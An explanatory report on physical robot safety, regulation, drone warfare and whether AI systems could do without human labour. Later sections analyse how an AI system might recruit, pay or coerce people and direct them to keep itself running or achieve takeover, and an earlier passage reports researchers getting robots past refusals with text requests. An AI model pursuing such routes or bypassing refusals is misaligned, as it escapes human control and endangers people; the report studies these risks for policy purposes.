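Most recorded injuries involve factory arms. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces between 1992 and 2017, many of them during maintenance. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* describes a typical maintenance accident, a non-fatal case from 2019 in which a worker went inside a machine to fix a laser and closed the interlocked door. An interlock normally stops the robot while the door is open, which protects people outside the cell but not someone who shuts the door from the inside.

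Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. A faster pace of work can also injure people, so these reports don't necessarily show that robots are hitting more workers.

The best-documented humanoid accident, which became public in June 2026, happened at an amusement park in Xinjiang. A Unitree G1 performing martial arts kicked a kindergarten boy in the stomach but did not seriously hurt him. The boy had leaned in close during a programmed spinning kick, according to *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, an article in *The Asia Business Daily* (Lim, 2026). Prada reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended".

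If so, the robot carried out its routine without a broken part or an AI error, and nothing kept the child out of reach. A rope barrier two metres from the robot would have prevented the injury. Lim estimates the force of the kick at about 100 newtons, which is probably too low. A hip joint that produces 100 newton-metres of torque can push with about 170 newtons at a foot 60 centimetres away, even before the leg gathers speed.

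Lim also mentions a G1 that injured a child with its arm during a dance in Shanxi, and a robot that left its track at a sports event and ran into a spectator. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*, reports that in August 2026 a Chinese robot training for a competition hit a wall, fell on its back and threw out sparks. Sparks suggest damage to the wiring or battery, so a fallen robot may be dangerous to pick up.

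A handful of accidents is a small number compared with the tens of thousands of humanoids that makers shipped in 2026, but it is a poor measure of the risk per hour. Most humanoids don't yet work close to people all day. Audiences film public shows, but a near miss in a warehouse may never reach the news.

### Bad decisions and attackers

Robots need different safeguards against broken parts, bad decisions by a learned model, and attackers. Inspections and duplicate sensors catch many broken parts, but they don't help when the hardware works and the model misjudges the situation. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table.

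Such mistakes are hard to rule out because the same movement can be harmless or do serious harm. Barez points out that a robot pours boiling water in the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

One possible safeguard is to train the AI model that controls a robot to refuse dangerous instructions. Barez and colleagues in the United States tested this on several robots. The robots rejected openly malicious orders, such as to hit a person, but the researchers got them to do hazardous things with other text requests, without touching the hardware. The tests show that refusals can fail, but they didn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

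Refusing harmful requests also solves only part of the problem. An innocent request such as "bring me the kettle" becomes dangerous if a toddler is in the way, and a robot model that turns images directly into joint commands may never have been trained to refuse requests. Perlo and colleagues note that reliable safety benchmarks are still scarce for robots, though chatbots have many. They want tests that cover the whole process, from camera input to arm movement.

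An attacker can also tamper with a robot before anyone gives it an order. Koetsier (2026), in *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, reports that researchers demonstrated a compromised robot that attacked a dummy hand although its main software had looked normal in security checks. Testing a robot's usual behaviour is therefore not enough to show that it is secure. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.

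In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded by putting foreign-made humanoids on a list that blocks new imports on security grounds (Constantin, 2026, *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears*). Unitree says its existing main products remain authorised (Ma, 2026, *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*). The ban may reduce the risk that a foreign government misuses a large fleet of robots, but it doesn't make American robots harder to hack or remove the foreign robots that customers already own.

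### Which rules applied in December 2026?

ISO 10218, the main international standard for factory robots, covers risk assessment, stop functions and safe design. One part applies to the robot and the other to the cell around it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised both parts in February 2025, for the first time since 2011, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*. Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them, but manufacturers often use them to show that they meet legal requirements.

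ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that walks. BSI, the British standards body, says that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and that the standard for service robots, ISO 13482, excludes industrial sites. So none of the three standards fully covers a humanoid in a factory.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. ISO says it covers robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", with any number of legs or wheels. In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft, an early version that national experts review. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says the project began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, which would end in mid-2028.

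Even then, the standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover household robots or the show in Xinjiang. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls.

In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Unlike a standard, the regulation is legally binding. In July 2026 the EU's "Digital Omnibus" removed machinery from the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. These requirements include data governance, technical documentation and human oversight, according to a UK government memorandum to the Northern Ireland Assembly.

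The change is meant to spare manufacturers two separate assessments of the same machine, according to EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to it on behalf of European trade unions. They imagine a forklift whose AI should brake for pedestrians but fails to recognise one, and which keeps no record to show why. They fear that such systems will have no binding rules for two years, and weaker rules after that.

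It is reasonable to fear a weaker version, since nobody has seen the final text. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk requirements, so the delay is not only about machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the August 2028 deadline for machines matches the date those requirements start to apply. Until then, manufacturers can choose to use the AI Act's standards.

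China's market regulator has approved six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Their "GB/T" label marks them as recommendations. Apart from the speed limit near people, they deal mostly with performance. *Beijing Daily* reports that, under the standards, a robot should update its estimate of its own posture at least 200 times a second and succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object. E Lei, who works at the centre that led the drafting of the motion-control part, calls such figures a minimum. A robot that just met the grasping target would still drop or miss one cup in ten, which would be unacceptable if the cups held hot tea.

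Compulsory rules may follow in China, where the industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards on 2 December 2026 (Stan, *Humanoid robot ethics standard*, 2026). They would cover areas including electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, data recording and ethics. Every robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace an incident to whoever was responsible. The public could comment from 3 to 9 December. Two days before the proposal, the science ministry had issued ethics guidelines asking developers to keep robots controllable and under human oversight (Xinhua, *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development*, 2026).

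| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | factory robots and their cells | in use, revised in February 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | in development, due around mid-2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | machines sold in the EU | applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU requirements for high-risk AI in machines | data, documentation, human oversight | due by 2 August 2028 |
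| Six Chinese national standards | humanoid performance and testing | approved, take effect on 1 April 2027 |
| Nine mandatory Chinese standards | safety, data recording, ethics and more | proposed on 2 December |

### Where the rules fall short on learned behaviour

Safety engineers traditionally map every path a robot arm can take and fence off the area it can reach. The fence protects people outside it even if the program has bugs, because the arm can't reach past it. This method can't be used for robots whose job is to move among people.

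Some of the Machinery Regulation's requirements are hard to apply to some robots. Perlo and colleagues quote its requirement that a machine must not act "beyond its defined task and movement space". An engineer can define both for a welding arm, but a household robot's task may be "tidy up" and its space is wherever its owner lives. The regulation also requires that people can correct a machine at all times. Perlo and colleagues ask whether this means steering it in real time or sending it a software update, and who should do it.

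Learned controllers are also harder to test than fixed programs, which an inspector can run through a full cycle and expect to give the same result the next day. A learned controller meets situations that nobody listed, so the evidence for its safety has to be statistical. To show with 95% confidence that a robot causes fewer than one serious accident per million hours, its maker needs about three million hours without one. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would take 150 days to log those hours. A major update to the model could change the robot's behaviour, and the earlier hours would then be poor evidence that the new version is safe.

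Self-driving cars are the closest precedent, and Perlo and colleagues find several useful ideas in the laws on them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes an authorised company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while a car drives itself. German law makes the vehicle's "keeper", roughly its owner, strictly liable for injuries once the car needs hardly any human input. EU drone rules require a remote pilot who takes responsibility for each flight. But Barez points out that a kitchen or a hospital room has no equivalent of the roads, lanes and traffic laws that cars have.

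### Proposals for closing the gaps

Perlo and colleagues make five recommendations: more safety research, certification before deployment, better industry standards, clear liability, and plans for the economic and social effects of robots. The plans include support for people who lose their jobs, which matters but wouldn't prevent injuries.

Certification would require each robot to pass safety tests and carry a description of its training, intended surroundings and safety measures. Requirements would depend on the risk, so a toy would face different tests from a driverless limousine. Finding someone to run the tests would be difficult. Perlo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect today's consumer-safety laboratories, which check materials and locking mechanisms, to evaluate a learning robot. They suggest a national laboratory, possibly within an existing AI safety institute.

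Their proposal for "black boxes" is easier to carry out. These would record a robot's sensor readings, and if possible its reasoning, in the minutes before an accident, so investigators could tell a broken sensor from a bad decision or an attack. Perlo and colleagues see a contradiction between the Machinery Regulation, which requires makers to keep safety data for a year, and the AI Act, which requires at least six months, but a maker who keeps the data for a year satisfies both. Privacy is a more serious problem, because a household robot's black box would contain video of people's homes.

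Perlo and colleagues want engineers to make actuators harder to hack and less likely to malfunction. Barez calls for safeguards that work even when the AI is wrong, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. A torque limit in the motor's own electronics would serve the same purpose, because the AI model could not change it.

Such limits can prevent many serious blows, but they can't be set below the strength the job requires. China's new standards recommend that humanoids doing heavy work be able to move 15 kilograms. Holding that weight half a metre from a joint takes about 74 newton-metres, and the same torque could crush a finger near the axis with almost 1,500 newtons. Covers over the joints would protect fingers better than these limits. The emergency brake would need the kneeling stop described earlier, because otherwise the robot would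 fall on the person the brake was meant to protect.

Liability would give companies a reason to pay for these measures. Perlo and colleagues ask whether the model's developer, the manufacturer or the person who gave the last instruction should be responsible when a robot runs a new AI model on old hardware. The kick in Xinjiang is a simpler case. If the robot worked as intended, the organiser could be responsible for letting children stand within reach, or the manufacturer for selling a kicking robot that didn't stop for them.

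## Would capable robots end the need for human cooperation?

Capable robots would reduce the number of people who must cooperate to cause large-scale harm, but probably not to zero for a long time. Cheap drones have already reduced that number in the war in Ukraine, using ordinary electric motors and no artificial muscles or humanoid robots. An AI system acting against people would find it harder to do without human cooperation, because people run the power stations and chip factories and do the repairs that keep it going.

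*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* argues that the most dangerous actions need several people to agree, and that an autonomous army able to reach remote islands and maintain itself would remove that need.

Numbers matter because any one person can refuse, or warn somebody. Suppose a plan needs *n* people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing in a way that stops it:

chance that nobody stops the plan = 0.99ⁿ

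A plan that needs 10 people has a 90% chance of success, one that needs 100 has a 37% chance, and one that needs 1,000 has a 0.004% chance. If machines replaced 900 of the 1,000 people, the chance would rise from 0.004% to 37%. Robots could therefore make the need for human cooperation a weaker check on such plans long before they replaced everyone.

Real refusals aren't independent, though. Orders, pay and fear can make a whole unit obey together, and armies have found enough willing people to commit atrocities. Refusal is also a check only when people know what they are taking part in. A worker who winds motors in a drone factory can't refuse to help with an attack that nobody has planned yet. The refusals that matter most come from soldiers, guards and pilots, and armed machines can take over parts of those jobs.

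### Drones in Ukraine

The most common weapon of this kind is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small aircraft, usually with four propellers, that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Most carry explosives and fly only once.

Ukraine and Russia both make drones by the million. In July 2026 President Zelensky said Ukraine makes 10 million a year and aims for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). At 10 million a year, Ukraine makes as many drones in a day and a half as the world shipped humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimates that Ukraine will make 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone this year, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. Russia planned to make 7.3 million, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited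 in the same article. At the end of 2023, Ukraine's goal was about one million.

Ukraine's military was still buying more in the autumn. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that drone orders from the ministry's procurement agency had grown 5.5-fold in a year. Deliveries had risen almost 3.7-fold, an increase of about 270% rather than the 370% in the title, and they cover only one agency's purchases, not all production.

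Drones now do most of the killing at the front. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says they account for over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). In June, RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (2026) attributed over 90% of Russian losses to drones and reported that they had hit more than 800,000 targets since January. These are one side's claims in a war, so the exact shares are uncertain.

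The machines are very cheap. *Ukraine Kills Russia's $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) describes a helicopter that cost about 47,500 times as much as the drone that destroyed it. A buyer could get 75 of these $400 drones for the price of the $30,000 robot in Binder's calculation.

One reason is that a drone's actuators are about as simple as actuators can be. A motor's high speed and low torque are a problem in a robot's elbow but suit a small propeller, so the motor can drive the propeller without a reducer. At four motors per drone, Firsov's estimate implies 32 to 36 million motors a year, about twice the number of robot reducers the world makes.

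These drones are not energy-efficient either. By a standard estimate, a two-kilogram drone with four seven-inch propellers needs about 350 watts to hover, assuming that half the electrical power is lost. That is 175 watts per kilogram, more than ten times what the illustrative 35-kilogram robot needs per kilogram to walk. The inefficiency hardly matters because a 20-minute flight takes less than 120 watt-hours, which a battery of about 0.6 kilograms can supply. Actuators that save energy or last for years would add little to an aircraft that flies once.

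### How many people does a drone strike need?

Guidance software has already reduced the human work behind each drone strike. Radio jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot just before impact. With terminal guidance, the drone's computer follows the target for the last part of the flight. According to Trench Art, terminal guidance came into large-scale use on FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

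The Washington think tank CSIS found that such guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. A module from one Ukrainian company costs $50 to $100. Adding one to a $400 drone would cut the cost per hit from $2,000–$4,000 to roughly $560–$710. Getting the motors for free couldn't save as much unless they made up nearly two-thirds of the drone's price.

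The number of pilots per hit falls too. If the hit rate rises from 15% to 75%, the same pilots can hit five times as many targets, even though a person still chooses every one. An army would need the cooperation of a fifth as many pilots to do the same damage.

Drones that choose their own targets would further reduce the need for human cooperation. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that systems able to operate without direct human control typically don't find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. In September 2026, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* still reported that AI could not fully replace the operator.

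Drones may already have killed soldiers without a human deciding to attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, about a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. Ukraine hasn't confirmed the test, and its official position is that it fields no such systems.

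If the claim is true, a single decision to switch on the swarm replaced the decisions of ten pilots, any of whom could have spared a surrendering soldier. Losing the video link also removes witnesses. Small Wars Journal notes that autonomous drones may leave few operator logs or recordings, so investigators would struggle to establish what happened or who was responsible.

According to the same article, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with the mass production of guidance modules. Perhaps the rule allows the software to follow a target once a person has chosen it. In the United States, a Department of Defense directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not make entirely clear what counts as appropriate. International talks on autonomous weapons had produced no binding rules by August 2026.

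McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years. She worries that the incentives of battle will displace human decisions about proportionate force and protecting civilians. Jamming creates one such incentive, because a drone that needs no link to an operator is hard to jam.

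Even then, killing from the air is only part of using force. Firsov says that Russia can take territory only by sending infantry, despite its millions of drones. Because of drones, it now attacks in groups of two to four soldiers instead of 30 to 50. A government that wanted to control a population would also need to search buildings, guard prisoners and run offices. Drones could frighten people into obeying, but they can't do most of these jobs.

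### Ground robots carry more than they fight

Ground robots have taken over some of the soldiers' work, mainly transport. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 203,019 supply and evacuation missions between January and November 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November.

These robots cover the last few kilometres, where drones make it too dangerous to drive a truck or walk. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that about 95% of ground-robot tasks in one Ukrainian brigade involve supplies or evacuation, and only 2% involve combat. By January 2026, the brigade's robots were delivering 300 tonnes a month, ten times as much as a year earlier.

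In March 2026 a ground robot travelled about 12 kilometres each way to fetch a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk. The round trip took 12 hours. An FPV drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived. In another rescue, the enemy destroyed six robots before the seventh reached a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days. Commanders can accept such losses because the robots carry no crew.

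Armed ground robots exist too. In August 2024, Ukrainian commandos crossed the Black Sea to raid Kinburn Spit. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat instead landed a ground robot with a machine gun and AI-assisted aiming there. The Decoder also reports that Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position with drones and ground robots alone. Both attacks still needed the cooperation of remote operators, planners and mechanics, though not of infantry.

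Most ground robots still depend heavily on people. UNITED24 Media describes them as remotely operated, and a November photograph in its article shows soldiers helping one that had driven onto sand. *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (Griessel, 2026) reports that Ukraine may receive 50,000 ground robots in 2026, but that they have too few standard parts to be easy to run at scale. Ground robots also need constant replacement. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) reports more than 500 hits on Russian ground robots in August.

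Humanoids don't appear in these figures. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes them as promising for specialised industrial and healthcare jobs, and says low-cost, autonomous robots that can withstand communication problems are transforming warfare. A humanoid makes little sense for carrying ammunition across a field, because wheels and tracks are cheaper than legs and a parked vehicle uses no energy to stay upright.

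### Taking over other people's robots

An attacker who can't build or buy an army of robots might hijack one. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the think tank RAND, warns that an enemy could take control of millions of civilian robots with a single software update, without their owners' agreement. The paper covers only this "insider threat", not armies that use their own robots.

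Vermeer and colleagues think an individual attacker could stalk people or cause one mass-casualty event, an organised group could cause several, and a hostile state could wage general war. Their most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks, while driverless cars block the highways and locomotives block the railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of America's container traffic.

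The scenario combines robots with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Without AGI, the attacker would need people to direct thousands of machines through unfamiliar tasks. A person or machine would also have to obtain and load the explosives. Today's robots are poorly suited to such an attack, because most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners and few humanoids do useful work. Cars and large drones are a more immediate concern.

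Vermeer and colleagues propose making each robot no more capable than its job requires. A housekeeping robot could have limited speed and torque, and a robot that doesn't need to grasp things could be built without hands. They also suggest allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, so that an attacker couldn't change a whole fleet wirelessly. A corrupted update from the manufacturer could still reach the robots, though more slowly.

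For the worst cases, the team proposes banning certain combinations of abilities. It is most concerned about robots that combine high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI model. But customers will want exactly those robots, and inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban. The team admits that few, if any, broad restrictions would avoid an economic cost.

People can also come to depend on robots. Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots had taken over the jobs of people trained to make repairs, there might be too few of those people left to repair the damage after an attack of this kind.

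### Why would an AI system need people?

An AI system runs on chips, which need electricity, cooling and repair. Cotra argues in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) that self-sufficient AI, which could meet all these needs without people, is a more useful milestone than whether AI is already "AGI".

In her debate with Lee, Cotra tests whether AI systems are self-sufficient by asking if they would keep running and making more of themselves after every human died of plague one day.

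In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates three stages of automation, which can apply to farming, AI production or any other industry:

- Adequacy: machines can produce something without people, however little.
- Parity: removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people.
- Supremacy: removing the people would increase output.

Farming hasn't reached even the first stage. Tractors and harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but if nobody could do farm work tomorrow, output would fall to zero. High productivity therefore doesn't show that machines could manage alone, and neither does a chip factory running with very few workers. Chess has reached the last stage, because a human partner only slows a chess computer down.

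This dependence gives an AI system a reason not to destroy people. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* argues that an AI system that harms the humans who maintain it undermines its own survival. If the power stations stopped, the AI system would stop too and could not carry out its plans.

The argument is sound for an AI system that plans ahead and understands what it depends on. It is much weaker for a system that makes a mistake, or that pursues a single result regardless of what happens afterwards. It also gives no reason to spare people who aren't needed.

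Some effects of losing human cooperation would be slow to appear. A data centre needs electricity continuously, but its chips last for years. If 5% of the working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% would still work after ten years. An AI system with a large stock of chips and a power supply that needed little maintenance could therefore do without chip factories for some time. It would still need people or robots to fix pumps, cables and transformers.

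AI's dependence on human labor is a better argument against extinction than against losing control. In the debate, Cotra calls self-sufficiency a requirement for killing everyone, and in her January essay she allows for a takeover in which people keep doing the necessary work. The research note attributes a broader view to her, that an AI takeover can't last without self-sufficiency.

### People as an AI system's hands

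An AI system that needed human labour could persuade people, pay them or threaten them. Persuasion, or something close to it, has already happened. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* notes that some users came to believe an AI system was sentient, formed an emotional bond with it and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. At least one alleged wrongful-death case against an AI company has followed.

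These cases show that some people will act on a chatbot's behalf, but they don't show that an AI system could use those people to carry out a plan. Even if it could, a few deluded users would not be able to run a power station.

An AI system could get help from far more people by paying them. Many contractors never meet the person who hires them, and clear instructions followed by prompt payment would look much the same from an AI system as from a person. The system would need money and some way to pass as a legitimate customer. But the people it hired wouldn't need to share its aims or even know them, so the chance that each one refuses could be far below the 1% assumed in the 0.99ⁿ calculation. Customer identity checks by banks, employers and laboratories would do more to prevent this than any limit on robots.

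Threats are less dependable because a coerced technician can work slowly, sabotage the equipment or ask for help. An AI system would therefore have to watch its workers closely, which might require robots or other people.

Cotra describes an extreme version, in which an AI system directs unskilled workers through earpieces and head-mounted cameras. The workers wouldn't need to know how a chip factory works, because the AI would tell them what to do at each step. Lee agrees that AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he doubts that people would put up with it.

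An AI system would have to be self-sufficient to replace humanity, but it may not need to last long to cause most other catastrophes. If it helped to release a dangerous pathogen or started a war, it could do enormous harm even if the power failed a month later. The attack on the Californian ports might take only hours, so the robots' batteries wouldn't need to last longer than they do now.

### Thousands of people or tens of millions?

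Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Lee doesn't dispute this, but they disagree about how far robots could reduce that number.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| People needed now | tens of millions | doesn't dispute this |
| People needed once robots do most of the physical work | plausibly thousands, alongside millions of robots | more than thousands, perhaps millions or far more |

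Neither bases these figures on a calculation. Lee says he doesn't know whether the number would be in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

Lee's number is high because robots may do 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. If the work of 30 million people shrank to 1%, it would in principle occupy 300,000. At 0.01%, it would occupy 3,000. But Lee points out that the remaining work is scattered. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile, up a telephone pole or in a crawl space when the robot gets stuck.

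Suppose 100,000 sites each need a person only occasionally, but always at short notice. Covering one site around the clock takes about 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so all the sites together would need about 420,000 people, even if each of them did very little work. Travelling repair crews could reduce that number if the sites could wait a few days.

The other obstacle is unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the world's chip factories if all their employees disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks. His reason is that thousands of workers know things like which settings keep a particular machine from failing.

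Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems will be able to learn an unfamiliar job from textbooks and trial and error. Clara Collier, the moderator, adds that a shortage of trained workers already makes it hard to build chip factories in the United States. Lee isn't convinced that profit will lead companies to automate all of the work. Routine jobs in these factories are probably automated already, and replacing the remaining workers might save their wages without producing many more chips.

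Automation driven by profit could stop well short of replacing all human labour, because an employer who has replaced 99% of it has little to gain from replacing the last 1%, which may be the hardest part. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots would learn many of the remaining tasks at once, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. If so, nobody would need a separate business case for automating each task.

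Cotra wants researchers to measure what AI systems depend on instead of guessing. They would map the whole supply chain for AI, count the people, machines and power plants it needs, and repeat the count over time. She asks, "How many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs?" She thinks it matters a lot whether AI systems need a million people or a thousand, because a thousand might be few enough to coerce or recruit.

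The count would have to distinguish specialists from people who could do the job by following instructions through an earpiece. A supply chain that needs 10,000 experienced chip engineers gives people more protection than one that needs 10,000 untrained workers, because engineers are harder to replace and better able to notice when something is wrong. The count should also record how soon AI systems would fail if each group stopped work. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* asks whether society could deliberately make AI systems more dependent on people. For example, a government could require power stations and chip factories to employ human staff, though this would make them somewhat less efficient.

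### Which of these dangers depend on better actuators?

| Route to harm | Whose cooperation it needs | What better actuators would change |
|---|---|---|
| Mass drone strikes | operators, suppliers and factory workers | very little |
| Occupying territory or policing a population | soldiers, guards and officials | a fair amount, if robots also get better hands and software |
| Hijacking civilian robots | the attackers, but not the robots' owners | more and stronger robots to hijack |
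| An AI system that pays, persuades or threatens people | its recruits | nothing |
| A brief catastrophe, such as a released pathogen | possibly a few laboratory workers | little, since laboratory robots can use mains power |
| Self-sufficient AI | nobody's | a great deal, mostly through price and durability |

Energy-efficient actuators might be most useful to an occupying force in robots that guard buildings. A humanoid sentry would stand still for most of its shift, which is when artificial muscles save the most energy. But a wall-mounted camera or a wheeled robot does much of the same job.

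For self-sufficient AI, wear matters far more than energy. Suppose it needed a million robots that each lasted three years. Factories would have to build about 333,000 a year to keep the number steady. If the robots' hands lasted only six weeks, as Tesla's reportedly did, the robots would also wear out more than 17 million hands a year. Halving the power each robot uses to move would save about 171 megawatts while all of them were working, around a sixth of what a one-gigawatt data centre draws.

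Cotra also describes a route that avoids this problem. Very capable AI systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had created small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks such technology could take decades to develop. If it arrived, better motors or artificial muscles for humanoids would hardly matter.

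## When could robots do without human labour?

Ajeya Cotra thinks AI systems will probably be able to do without human labour within ten years, while Timothy Lee's best guess is about 50 years. They were answering the same question, so they must read the evidence differently. Many other forecasts seem to conflict only because they are about different achievements, such as assembling a computer or building a house.

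### What have people predicted?

On 5 January 2026, Cotra predicted that by early 2036 AI systems could probably keep growing for centuries without people. She also thought this might be possible within five years. Lee gave his own dates when he and Cotra debated the question later that year.

Other forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Denain and Rivière released a series of robotics questions there in April 2026 to accompany their study of robot production. The forecaster exmateriae posted many of them, including one about building a house. Related Metaculus questions include *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* and *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new*, which concerns robots that learn tasks from video. An older question (Metaculus, 2024) is about a robot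 that can change a nappy.

Expert surveys mostly cover software. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate forecasting records.

| Who and when | Question | Forecast | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | Could AI systems survive and multiply if every human died? | more likely than not by early 2036 | companies are automating mental and physical work at once, and AI is becoming more capable in general |
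| Lee, in Cotra and Lee, 2026 | the same | under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10–20% never | physical technology spreads slowly, and robots lack good hands and durability |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | When can robots on sale build a personal computer unaided? | August 2030 | standard parts help, but handling several parts precisely is hard |
| exmateriae's question, December 2026 | When can general-purpose robots build a small house unaided? | August 2032 | none listed |
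| Metaculus, October 2025 | When will there be a reliable, general household robot? | August 2032 (range 2029 to 2038) | none listed |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | When can a robot change a nappy? | July 2041 | none listed |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Will a robot under $20,000 learn new tasks from video before 2030? | 74% | prices are falling, but complex tasks still need remote control |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, June 2026 | When will AI succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more? | 50% chance by 2030 | — |

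Only 16 people had forecast the house question and 19 the computer question, so a few enthusiasts could move either date.

The software forecast already looks too slow, because AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The superforecasters' median of 2028 was closer, while the public's median was 2037. None of these dates is an estimate of when a robot could repair a transformer.

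In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say that AI in 2030 best matches a "rapid" scenario. This is a forecast of the panel's answers, not the probability of rapid progress. An expert could expect a quarter of their colleagues to choose that scenario and still think it very unlikely. The institute changed the wording of its report after critics pointed out the difference.

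### Different questions or different evidence?

On Metaculus, the computer and nappy forecasts are 11 years apart. Changing a nappy is harder in one important way, because a baby wriggles and a robot can't undo an injury by starting again. Some of the gap may also reflect when the forecasts were made, since the forecast for a cheap robot that learns from video rose from 45% to 74% between October 2025 and July 2026.

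Lee's date also changes with the question, shifting by a decade or more if AI is allowed to direct willing humans instead of robots. But his median and Cotra's are about 40 years apart on the original question, so most of that gap must come from how they interpret the evidence.

Lee relies heavily on the examples of self-driving cars and delivery robots. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and people tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99%. That requires a hundredfold reduction in errors, which takes 6.6 years if errors halve every year and 13 if they halve every two years, so small errors in the estimated pace shift the date by years. Waymo's cars now work, but Lee expects the company to need years more to build enough of them and get approval in enough places. Starship's delivery robots spread slowly even though they needed no major breakthrough.

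These cases are good evidence against assuming that a working prototype will soon be in wide use. They are weaker evidence about AI that learns new jobs quickly, because each company was automating a single job with earlier methods. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn many jobs together. She also doubts that rules, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology worked, since the industry is keen to automate and not heavily regulated. A delay that short is plausible for a chip designer, but mines and power stations are much more regulated.

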